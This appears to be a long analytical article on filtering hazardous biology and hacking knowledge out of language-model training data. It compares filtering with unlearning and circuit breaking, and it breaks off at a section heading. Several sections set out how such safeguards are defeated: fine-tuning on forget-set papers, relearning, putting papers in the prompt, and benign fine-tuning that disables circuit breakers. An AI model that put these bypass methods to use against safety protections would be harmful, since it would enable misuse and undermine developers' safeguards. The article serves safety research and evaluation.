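After both stages, the weak filter had removed annealing documents including a news report on how a new coronavirus strain might affect oil prices, a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It had also removed a set of French translation exercises, one of which mentions drought monitoring. The researchers suspect that the classifier handles such exercises badly because its training text was all in English.

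A developer can delete so many documents because web documents overlap heavily. In the example, the filter leaves 91.6 million documents, including about eleven in twelve of the harmless ones, and there are many other reports on oil prices during the pandemic. The share of target documents falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 46,000. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately erred towards deleting too much, because missing a target does more harm than deleting a basketball article. They kept the amount of training equal by letting the filtered models go through the remaining text slightly more than once.

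But the harmless losses are concentrated in medicine. The removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues print include papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B and an article on lung transplant rejection. Someone who wanted a medical assistant would miss these, and general tests have few questions that would reveal the gap. To test harmless biology, they used high-school and college questions and left out virology and medical genetics, which overlap with WMDP. RMU did some of its worst unintended damage in virology, so any similar damage from filtering went largely unmeasured. They acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks miss.

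### What the filtered models did not learn

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They therefore showed three other models the options without the questions and set aside the 405 questions that all three still answered correctly, leaving a "robust" set of 868. They also put 1,076 questions in the cloze format. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and chance is 25% in the first three rows.

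| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP biology, robust set | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP biology, cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

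Filtering left general ability intact. The weak filter raised the average score on the four general tests by almost two points, but nearly all of the gain came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story. The gain is probably noise, since there is no obvious reason a virology filter would improve that skill.

The filtered models score at chance on the cloze questions, as one would expect of models that lack the knowledge. On the robust set they score 34% to 35%, so they seem to have kept about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing.

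Some of the filtered models' accuracy probably doesn't come from knowledge. The three models that saw only the answer options, not the questions, scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1% on the full set of 1,273 questions. Removing the 405 questions that all three got right leaves the robust set, on which they must have scored between 27% and 34%. A filtered model that scores 34% is therefore near the top of the range these three reached. The three models are much more capable than the filtered ones, though, and some of their guesses may have relied on real knowledge of biology.

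A failed experiment supports the same reading. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, then added the rewritten papers to the annealing text, hoping the filtered models would learn the falsehoods. Instead, the papers often raised those models' scores. Since the papers were meant to contain no correct advanced biology, the researchers suspect that they made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit patterns in the answer options.

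They also tested whether the filtered models did badly only because they had seen fewer multiple-choice questions. They gave the baseline and the weak-filter model extra training on nearly 99,000 such questions. Both models' scores on the robust set rose by about two points, and the gap between them did not change.

A more serious limitation is that the baseline did not have much knowledge to begin with. To save money for the filtering experiments, O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50% on the public WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size, scores 72% on the same questions and 46% in the cloze format. The baseline's cloze score was 36%, so the filter only had to lower it by about 11 points.

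Still, the filtered models seem to have learned little from any target documents the filter missed. If 0.1% of the 410 million pretraining documents were targets, a filter with 98% recall would miss about 8,000 of them, far more than the thirty papers that are enough for unlearning. Unlearning may need only enough text for a model to recognise the subject, but answering the questions takes particular facts, and a model probably has to see each one many times to learn it.

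These scores measure only the knowledge in a model's weights. The filtered models do well on biology questions when the prompt includes a passage with the answer.

### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its own experiment in the same month. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tested six ways of scoring documents to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that needed the least compute looked for names from a list of dangerous substances and organisms. Another, FastText, scored a document by its pairs of adjacent words. A third compared the predictions of two language models, only one of which had been trained on hazardous text. If that model predicted a document much better than the other did, the document was probably hazardous.

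The remaining methods used a constitution, a written set of rules for what counts as harmful. Chen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large, capable model, judge documents using two versions of the rules. They also fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

They had no labelled documents on which to compare these methods, so they made some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU to produce the harmless documents, and a version of it without refusal training answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful ones. They ranked the methods by F1, which combines precision P and recall R in a single number:

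F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A filter with 58% precision and 98% recall gets 0.73. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the better set of rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second, at 0.94.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model scanned everything. Chen and colleagues tested the small model alone, with the list of names as an additional check, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. The list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter useless, and the model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text.

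Chen and colleagues think the test documents were too unlike real pretraining text. In the test, a classifier had to separate a chatbot's answers to WMDP questions from its answers to school science questions, and each answer was direct and on a single subject. Pretraining text includes patents, forum threads and scanned textbooks, in which a dangerous detail may take up one paragraph in forty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have found the test documents unusually easy to sort because it wrote the harmless ones and a version of it wrote the harmful ones. Chen and colleagues add that what counts as harmful may be too subtle to put into instructions, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. The difference between 0.94 and 0.96 was also a weak reason to expect the larger model to do better on real text.

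They chose the small model alone and pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. To keep the amount of text equal, they drew the filtered set from a larger pool. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Both figures have a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues report this as a 33% reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would earn:

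1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.33

Measuring the reduction in the model's above-chance score is reasonable, but the percentage alone makes the effect easy to overestimate. On 100 questions, the unfiltered model gets about nine more right than a guesser would, and the filtered model gets about six more. If the two margins of error are independent, the true reduction could plausibly be between about 28% and 39%. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly, and neither did scores on ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects that a filter that removed too much would damage first. The mathematics results were noisy.

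By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 46% of the baseline's advantage over guessing on the full set of biology questions, and the weak filter removed 42%. The two studies' results are therefore closer than they look. Much of the difference between 33% and "chance level" comes from the cloze format, for which Chen and colleagues did not report results. Chen and colleagues also covered more kinds of weapon and chose a threshold that avoided any loss of useful ability, while O'Brien and colleagues deliberately deleted too much.

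### Removing words instead of documents

Both of these filters discard a whole document because of one part of it. This wastes text, and the filters may also miss hazardous sentences in documents mostly about something else. A model can learn a lot from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) therefore filters individual tokens.

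The researchers could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They wanted a model that knows biology but not medicine. Removing medicine is in one respect harder than removing specialist virology, because people write about symptoms and drugs in many places besides journals.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because nobody has a large collection of text with each medical word marked. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. They used one for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and identified 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it. They then extended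 the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

Labeling a whole corpus this way would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a small classifier on the labels. It reads text in both directions because it needs the context on both sides to tell whether a word like "virus" belongs to medicine or computer security. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

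Rathi and Radford applied the filter during training by leaving the medical tokens out of the loss, the average penalty that pretraining reduces, so the model was not trained to predict them. In one version, loss masking, the model could still use the medical words as context for predicting what came next. In the other, removal, they also replaced the medical words with a meaningless placeholder. Removal prevents the model from learning anything from the words themselves, but it leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

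One experiment compared filtering individual tokens with filtering whole documents, using models of 521 million parameters trained on text with between 3% and 50% of the tokens removed. Across that range, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability.

They then trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters to see how the effect changes with size. They expressed it as a slowdown:

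slowdown = compute spent on the filtered model / compute with which an unfiltered model would predict medical text equally well

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. The 1.8-billion-parameter model with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering, because unfiltered models get steadily better at medicine as they grow and filtered models improve much more slowly.

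The 7,000 figure should be treated with some caution. Rathi and Radford say their models span two orders of magnitude of compute, and 7,000 is almost four, so it presumably depends on extending the trend for unfiltered models well below the smallest one they trained. The figure is also based on how well a model predicts medical text, which is what the filter interferes with, and they point out that this measure favours loss masking in particular.

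Exams are a fairer test, and the two kinds of filtering gave much closer results on them. The 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance with either kind of filtering on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam, though the token-filtered models did somewhat worse on the American exam. Scores on subjects outside biology and medicine did not fall, and token filtering lowered biology scores only slightly. The difference was clearer when the models wrote their own answers to common health questions. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers and found the token-filtered models' at least ten times less likely to be correct than the baseline's. One model wrote that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Document filtering did less damage to the answers.

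Rathi and Radford also tested how label quality affects the filter by flipping some labels at random. Even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for deletion, which removes nearly all of the medical text and most of everything else. Larger models can then learn the other subjects from what remains, though they still end up worse than they would have been without the deletions. O'Brien and colleagues made the same trade-off with their blocklist.

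Token removal made it easier to teach models to refuse medical questions, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising them. After the same refusal training, models with token removal declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and did not become noticeably more likely to decline ordinary ones. Models with document filtering refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models only had to distinguish words they had trained on from words they had not.

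They have two reservations about how their results apply to larger models. They labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they trained, but a frontier developer has no more capable model to use. The benefit of size may also reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might work out a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. They call for experiments above seven billion parameters to test this.

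### What OpenAI reported

Companies that train much larger models also filter their training text. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the document that accompanied its open-weight models of August 2025, reports that the company filtered the pretraining text for harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, using the filters it had built for GPT-4o. The text ran to trillions of tokens and emphasised science, coding and general knowledge. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, adds that they also cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The researchers also fine-tuned the models as an attacker might before the company decided to release them.

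None of this shows how well the filter worked. To measure that, OpenAI would have had to pretrain a second model on unfiltered text, as O'Brien and Chen did with much smaller models. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of the leading developers who mention filtering says precisely what or how much they removed, how they removed it, or how they evaluated the result.

If the gpt-oss models did turn out to know more hazardous biology than the models in *Deep Ignorance*, one of several possible explanations would be that halving a dataset is a weak filter. Suppose that ten documents in a dataset each state the same fact. If a developer deletes half of the dataset at random, five of the ten remain on average, and the chance that at least one remains is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. The model would almost certainly still be trained on the fact, though less often.

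Strictness is another difference. A research group can use a blocklist that deletes one document in twelve without much harm, because nobody depends on its model for medical or scientific work. OpenAI wanted its models to be good at science, so it had a reason to delete less. It also trained on several times as much text, so even a filter with the same recall would have let through several times as many hazardous documents, and its model was better able to learn from them.

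## The view that removed knowledge can be put back

Even if a filter keeps every hazardous paper out of a model's training text, the papers are still in PubMed, and anyone who has downloaded the model can train it on them or paste one into a prompt. Sceptics conclude that removing the papers gains a developer little more than time. Some add that a capable model may not need the papers, because much of their content follows from general biology and chemistry.

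The argument about the papers is that when a literature is easy to find and recognise, it is easy to remove but also easy to restore, because anyone who can assemble a forget set can train a model on it. The biology papers that Li and colleagues collected have been used both to remove knowledge and to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from them and later fine-tuned the filtered models on them to see how much knowledge came back.

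Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, has said publicly that the company did not think filtering training data was the right protection against chemical and biological weapons. He said that removing only text directly about such weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do, and that broader filtering gave mixed results. Wei thought that making models truly unhelpful for weapons work would probably mean removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would make them much less useful for legitimate science. He also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

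A co-author of *Deep Ignorance* replied that Wei had left out most of what a reader would need to judge the result. Wei did not say how carefully Anthropic had filtered the documents, whether the tests were exams or practical tasks, or whether Anthropic had replaced the deleted documents with harmless biology. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, such replacement had prevented most of the damage to ordinary biology knowledge. Outsiders can't check Wei's account because he gave no figures, but it comes from a company that had published an encouraging filtering result of its own.

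### Recovery after unlearning

If an unlearned model's biology score rises after it trains on a few biology papers, it may have learned the answers from the papers, or the answers may still have been in its weights and the training only undid whatever was blocking them. Unblocking old knowledge should take much less text than learning it from scratch, so the amount of text needed helps show which happened.

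In 2024, several groups tried to put removed knowledge back into unlearned models. O'Brien and colleagues list the longest run each group reported, measured in steps (single adjustments of the weights). Sheshadri and colleagues used two examples and 20 steps, Deeb and Roger up to 628 examples and 1,570 steps, and Łucki and colleagues up to 1,000 examples and 3,000 steps. Some of the listed runs were much longer than necessary. From this research and similar work in 2025, O'Brien and colleagues conclude that several hundred steps or fewer consistently undo the existing safeguards.

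In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), researchers attacked models unlearned with methods related to RMU and often restored their accuracy to nearly that of the original model. A few passages from the forget set, or on related subjects, were enough, but unrelated passages did not work. Fine-tuning on the biology material also restored knowledge of computer security. Biology papers don't contain answers to hacking questions, so those answers must still have been in the weights.

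*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compares many unlearning methods on four models, with the same amount of relearning for each. Sixteen of the altered models regained more than five percentage points on the forgotten subjects. Models altered with the methods that looked best before relearning regained the most. The largest gain, almost 28 points from a score near chance, was in Zephyr-7B altered with RMU. A developer who picked a method by its WMDP score would therefore tend to pick one that is easy to reverse.

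A higher score after relearning doesn't always mean that knowledge has returned. In one case in the same research, unlearning had badly damaged the model, and the extra training partly repaired its general ability.

### Ten thousand steps against a filter

A filtered model should be harder to restore because it has to learn the material for the first time. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps (about 305 million tokens, or two passes through the papers). The test was severe because the exam questions came from these same papers. The filtered models' scores could rise, but stayed well below those of the unfiltered model on both multiple-choice and cloze questions.

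O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a later relative of RMU, on an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a small set of added weights so that the model's activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, while its activations on harmless text stay the same. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much hostile fine-tuning as models with this kind of protection.

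The difference also appeared when the fine-tuning had nothing to do with biology. Training on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, since ordinary training can't uncover biology that a model never learned. But the same training quickly disabled the circuit-breaking protection, so a hospital or school that fine-tunes a downloaded model could remove that protection by accident.

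O'Brien and colleagues then tried restoring the knowledge with the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that their classifier had scored as most hazardous. With the same number of tokens, these documents restored less than the WMDP papers did, especially on the cloze questions. The sceptics are therefore right that a good forget set is also good material for teaching the knowledge back. Here the forget set worked better than the top-scoring part of the text whose removal had left the models ignorant, though everything the filter removed would probably work better than that part alone.

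Still, 10,000 steps is not many. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person able to run 100 steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands. At the rate of their pretraining runs, 305 million tokens would take about nine processor-hours. Fine-tuning on a smaller machine would be less efficient, but even several times that much computing would cost very little. A longer run might well have closed the gap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that in small protein models, retraining on the withheld data leaves no measurable gap.

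### Is good restoring text hard to get?

O'Brien and colleagues answer that data may be the obstacle, even though computing isn't. They note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and infer that collecting text good enough to restore the knowledge could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. WMDP is also fairly harmless by design. Someone restoring truly dangerous knowledge would have to find and recognise truly dangerous documents, which should be harder.

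The $200,000 is a poor guide to an attacker's costs, though, because it paid for the exam as well as the documents, and an attacker doesn't need the exam. The biology papers are in PubMed, and an attacker can gather them with the same index a developer would use.

Quality does matter, as the weaker result with the 80,000 removed documents suggests. A filtered model also has to learn particular facts, so the thirty papers that are enough to undo unlearning would probably not restore much. An attacker could have another model write out the facts, but if that model knows them, the attacker has less reason to use the filtered one.

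The strength of the scarcity argument therefore depends on how dangerous the knowledge is. The argument is weak for the middle level that WMDP covers, because that knowledge is in journals. It is stronger for the most dangerous material, since much of that may be unpublished or scattered, and the people best able to select it need a model's help least. O'Brien and colleagues say that nobody yet understands well how the effort spent collecting such text relates to how much knowledge it restores.

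### Training against a subject

Even if attackers can always retrain a model, a developer can still try to make the retraining take longer. A filter withholds text about subjects such as medicine or virology, but it doesn't train the model against learning them later. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can go further by training the model against the unwanted subject throughout pretraining. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge.

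They pretrained models of four sizes, from 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters, on educational web pages. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranking ones until a fifth of all the tokens were gone. The most medical quarter of the removed text then became material for suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step on this text in the opposite direction, so that its predictions of medical text got worse. In simplified form:

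ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × g(remaining text)

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × g(medical text)

Here g is the gradient, the direction of weight change that increases the prediction penalty fastest; η is the ordinary step size; and c makes the suppression step larger. Glarou and Jaggi set c to 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers from PubMed and counted the tokens it needed to predict such papers as accurately as a model pretrained without any filter. The table gives the counts in millions. The RMU row is for a filtered model to which they applied RMU after pretraining.

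| Protection | 113M | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression raised the amount of text needed for relearning more than 20-fold over filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. RMU added little at any size. Token filtering only about doubled the amount of text needed, although Rathi and Radford reported a 7,000-fold slowdown for it, so a large slowdown in pretraining doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

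The largest suppressed model predicted ordinary text almost as well as the unfiltered one. It did somewhat worse on biology questions than the filtered model but better than the token-filtered one, so suppression did moderate damage to this neighbouring subject.

The results depended heavily on some design choices. Training software keeps running statistics on past adjustments to a model and uses them to shape the next one. When ordinary training and suppression shared these statistics, the finished model seemed to know much less medicine, but nearly all of this extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing them also did far more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. As with unlearning, a model's score before an attack was a poor predictor of its score afterwards.

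Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge the limits of their results. Medical text brought every protected model back to the unfiltered model's level within the amounts they tested. The best-protected model needed 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining data, and a person could gather that much text from a few hundred papers. The models are small, and the results for medicine may not apply to hazardous knowledge. The trend with size is encouraging, but it would have to continue through models hundreds of times larger to matter for the most capable open models.

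These figures seem to conflict with the *Deep Ignorance* results. The largest filtered model in *DETER* caught up after about 5 tokens of medical text for every million tokens of pretraining, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were still behind after about 555 tokens per million. This is probably because the two studies measured different things. How well a model predicts medical papers depends partly on their style and common vocabulary, which it can pick up quickly, whereas WMDP tests particular facts. A developer who cares about facts should probably give more weight to WMDP, although a different exam might have shown recovery sooner.

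*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes another way to build in resistance during pretraining, besides suppression. It localises what a model learns about biology so that researchers can remove it afterwards. In a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, the removal withstood hostile fine-tuning, but it covered all of biology, a much broader target than dangerous virology.

### Putting the knowledge in the prompt

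A model can use information it has never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt. A model with a search tool can find the information itself.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with a new exam. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question from the abstract of each of 1,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set. They asked for questions that an expert could answer from memory, that others would find hard without the abstract, and that anyone could answer with it. The models took the exam with and without the abstracts. With them, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered model.

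When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models resisted answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts how a model processes text on the subject, whether the text comes from memory or from the prompt, while filtering affects what the model learns in training. The combination also resisted some other attacks better, such as prompts that begin with a series of worked examples.

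They then combined the two attacks by fine-tuning the protected models before giving them the open-book exam. None of the models withstood the combination. The separate results make this unsurprising, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract supplies what the filter withheld, so the attacker doesn't need 10,000 steps of training to teach the model virology.

Abstracts are short, and the questions were easy for anyone who had read them. So the result shows that a filtered model can read a biology paper, but not that it gives much help to someone who could read the same paper. O'Brien and colleagues made this point in their original defence of filtering, where they argued that an attacker who can use a search tool can also search without the model.

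Kyle O'Brien no longer finds that reassuring. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that *Deep Ignorance* had been too optimistic, and that he should have written it more from the attacker's point of view. He said filtering prevents learning but is insufficient for open-weight models. He had judged the danger by the chatbots of mid-2025, which offered little to people who already had the relevant documents. His own work changed his mind, because he knows how to program yet still gets what he called tremendous help from Claude agents that run his experiments around the clock.

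The comparison is limited because O'Brien's experiments run on computers, while an attacker with a virus has to work in a laboratory. But it does answer the old argument, because a person who can read one paper may still be unable to find and combine fifty, and an agent may do that for them. The open-book exam did not test this because it supplied only one abstract per question.

O'Brien now thinks that developers need open-weight models that can neither learn the target knowledge nor reason about it when it appears in the prompt, and that nobody yet knows how to build them. He worries that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. Others in the discussion doubted that companies see it that way, since they had seen few open-weight developers discuss filtering much.

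Some critics have argued that even a flawless filter would be redundant. They say a developer must still keep the model from looking up dangerous knowledge, either by training it not to or by monitoring its use, and a developer who can do that doesn't need the filter. This argument is somewhat persuasive for a closed model, whose developer sees every question and answer. But users of an open-weight model can get around both measures, so a filter is one of the few protections left, though only a partial one.

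A company that keeps its model closed can even benefit from how easily a filtered model learns the removed material. The *Deep Ignorance* co-author who replied to Wei suggested that a company pretrain a model on filtered text and offer it to the public, then continue pretraining a copy on the removed documents for registered biologists. Li and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for unlearning, but the company would have to remove the knowledge first.

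### Working it out from general science

According to the argument from reconstruction, a model might work out removed knowledge even if nobody fine-tuned it or gave it a search tool. People once worked out everything in the virology literature from what was already known, and a model that reasons well enough might do the same. A user could describe what they want by its properties, without using any of the terms a filter targets, and the model might arrive at the dangerous answer without having seen it in training. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove a great deal of ordinary science or weaken the model's reasoning, and either would ruin the model for its legitimate users. One reply, from 2025, was that this kind of reconstruction resembles invention, which language models had so far been poor at. That reply would no longer hold if models became good at invention.

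How well a model can reason its way back to removed knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. Reasoning alone cannot produce the name of a particular strain or the result of an experiment that could have gone either way. Reasoning from general principles works better for narrowing down a method, such as the order of steps in a procedure, because many of the steps follow from what the procedure has to achieve. The models in *Deep Ignorance* kept their school and college biology and still scored at about chance on the cloze questions, so general biology was not enough for models of that size to work out the specialist facts. But those models were weak, and they could not reason at length on the exam.

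*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could infer a censored fact from hints scattered through its training text. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and five places identified only by made-up names such as "City 50337", with about 5,000 statements for each place. Afterwards the model could often answer questions about which country a place was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. In other experiments, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or wrote down the definition of a function after seeing only its inputs and outputs.

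The results were unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted. These tests were much easier than piecing together a dangerous method from a filtered corpus would be. The hidden places were Paris, Tokyo and other cities the model already knew well, so it only had to connect a new name to old knowledge. The hints were also concentrated in a short stretch of training, whereas hints about a dangerous method would be scattered among trillions of tokens on other subjects.

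Programming offers a closer comparison. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers pretrained a model of about seven billion parameters on text from which they had filtered code in the programming language Rust. In a test of Rust programming, 17.6% of the model's programs compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a form it could run, compared with 44.7% for a model trained without the filter. The filtered model presumably learned what it knew of Rust from similar languages and from any Rust that the filter missed, but it is hard to tell how much came from each.

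The researchers then continued training the filtered model on ordinary, unfiltered text. After 500 million tokens, 37.4% of its programs compiled, against 41.1% for the other model, a difference within the margins of error. It learned Rust much faster than it would have from nothing because it already knew how to program. If hazardous biology behaves like Rust, a model with strong general knowledge of biology will need less of the missing literature to catch up, and filtering will protect better models less. But Rust has much more in common with other programming languages than the laboratory methods for a dangerous virus have with a biology textbook, so the comparison may overstate the risk.

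A direct test would remove a result and everything that gives it away, then ask the model to work it out. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes this to find out whether language models can make discoveries. Yang would remove a theorem, its paraphrases and the intermediate results that lead to it, then have the model prove the theorem again and use software to check the proof. He has not run the experiment. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor *DETER* includes a test like this, and the public debate over filtering has largely gone on without one for hazardous biology.

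The test would be harder to run on reverse genetics. The results that lead up to it include a lot of ordinary molecular biology, and Wei thought removing that much would make a model useless to scientists. Software can check a proof, but confirming a reconstructed laboratory method takes an experiment or an expert who already knows the answer. Researchers would also have good reason not to publish a success.

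## How clear the boundary is for software exploits and protein sequences

Most of the evidence on removing hazardous knowledge comes from virology, or from medicine used as a stand-in for it. The same approach can work in another field only if a program can tell the hazardous documents from the useful ones and the model can't pick up the same ability from the documents that stay. Exploit writing and biological sequences each meet these conditions only in part. Anyone can collect write-ups of exploits, but much of the skill in them is ordinary programming, which a model can learn from the remaining documents. Records of viral genes and proteins name the virus, so a program can remove them almost without error, but the records are public and models can easily relearn them.

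### Where exploit writing overlaps with programming

To write an exploit, a person reads the target's code, works out how it handles input that its author didn't expect, and writes and debugs a program that supplies such input. Programmers do most of this whenever they track down a crash. A filter can delete an account of how somebody broke into a particular system, but it can't delete everything programmers write about memory, debugging and operating systems without ruining the model as a coding assistant. The poor match between the WMDP computer security documents and the exam questions also suggests that knowledge of exploits is hard to separate from ordinary programming knowledge.

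Published exploits also go out of date faster than published biology methods. A method for growing a virus stays useful for decades, so removing it takes away something an attacker needs. An exploit stops working on a machine once the owner fixes the flaw. The most valuable flaws are unfixed, and often nobody has written about them, so there is nothing to remove. Old write-ups matter mainly as worked examples that teach a person or a model how to attack other programs.

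Regulators can draw the line by a tool's purpose. According to The Indian Express, China proposed rules in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict exports of tools that help people find vulnerabilities. A developer sorting training text has a harder job, because the same tutorial could help someone build either kind of tool.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

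Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, tried the sorting on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model with about 2.8 trillion parameters, and published a comparison. It announced the model on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of subjects.

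*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of its model's hacking ability. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as it received more training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in two stages of training. In mid-training, which follows pretraining and uses a more selective body of text, the material had come in with the general data. In reinforcement learning, some of the tasks were about security. For the open release, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

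Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model gets the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%.

Both figures are far above Kimi K3's 33.3%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that score and one for a rival open model from DeepSeek. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* gives a score for another open model, GLM-5.3. All these scores are multiples of 1/21, so the test probably has 21 tasks. The last column assumes 21 tasks.

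| Model | Score | Tasks solved, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% | 19 |

If the test is this small, the measured effect of the removal is only two tasks. If two equally able models failed six tasks between them, chance alone would split the failures two and four, or more unevenly, about two times in three. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the removal did anything. The rise from 7 tasks to 17, however, is too large to be due to chance.

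Allowing three attempts also makes the two versions look more alike. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 43%. These figures are rough because the tasks are surely not equally hard, but an attacker with only one attempt would notice the removal more than the published scores suggest.

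At face value, the extra training taught the unrestricted version to solve twelve more tasks than Kimi K3, and the restricted version still learned ten of them. At least three explanations are possible. Moonshot's filter may have missed much of the security material, which the company said had come in with general data. General programming practice may have taught the model to write exploits without that material. Or Kimi K3 may already have known the techniques from pretraining, since Moonshot built the new model on K3's weights and Maier mentions removal only at the two later stages. The model may then have needed only more practice at long programming tasks to use them.

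In *Closing in on Mythos 5*, Alex Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reports that Moonshot attributes the model's improved security skills to better coding data in general. Colville concludes that filtering slows such gains but does not stop them while general coding ability keeps improving. Similarly, in the experiment with the programming language Rust, a model that already knew how to program needed little Rust to catch up. But Moonshot's figures aren't enough to distinguish the three explanations. Maier notes that the company published no information on its training data, so outsiders cannot judge how much the filter caught.

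### What outsiders have been able to check

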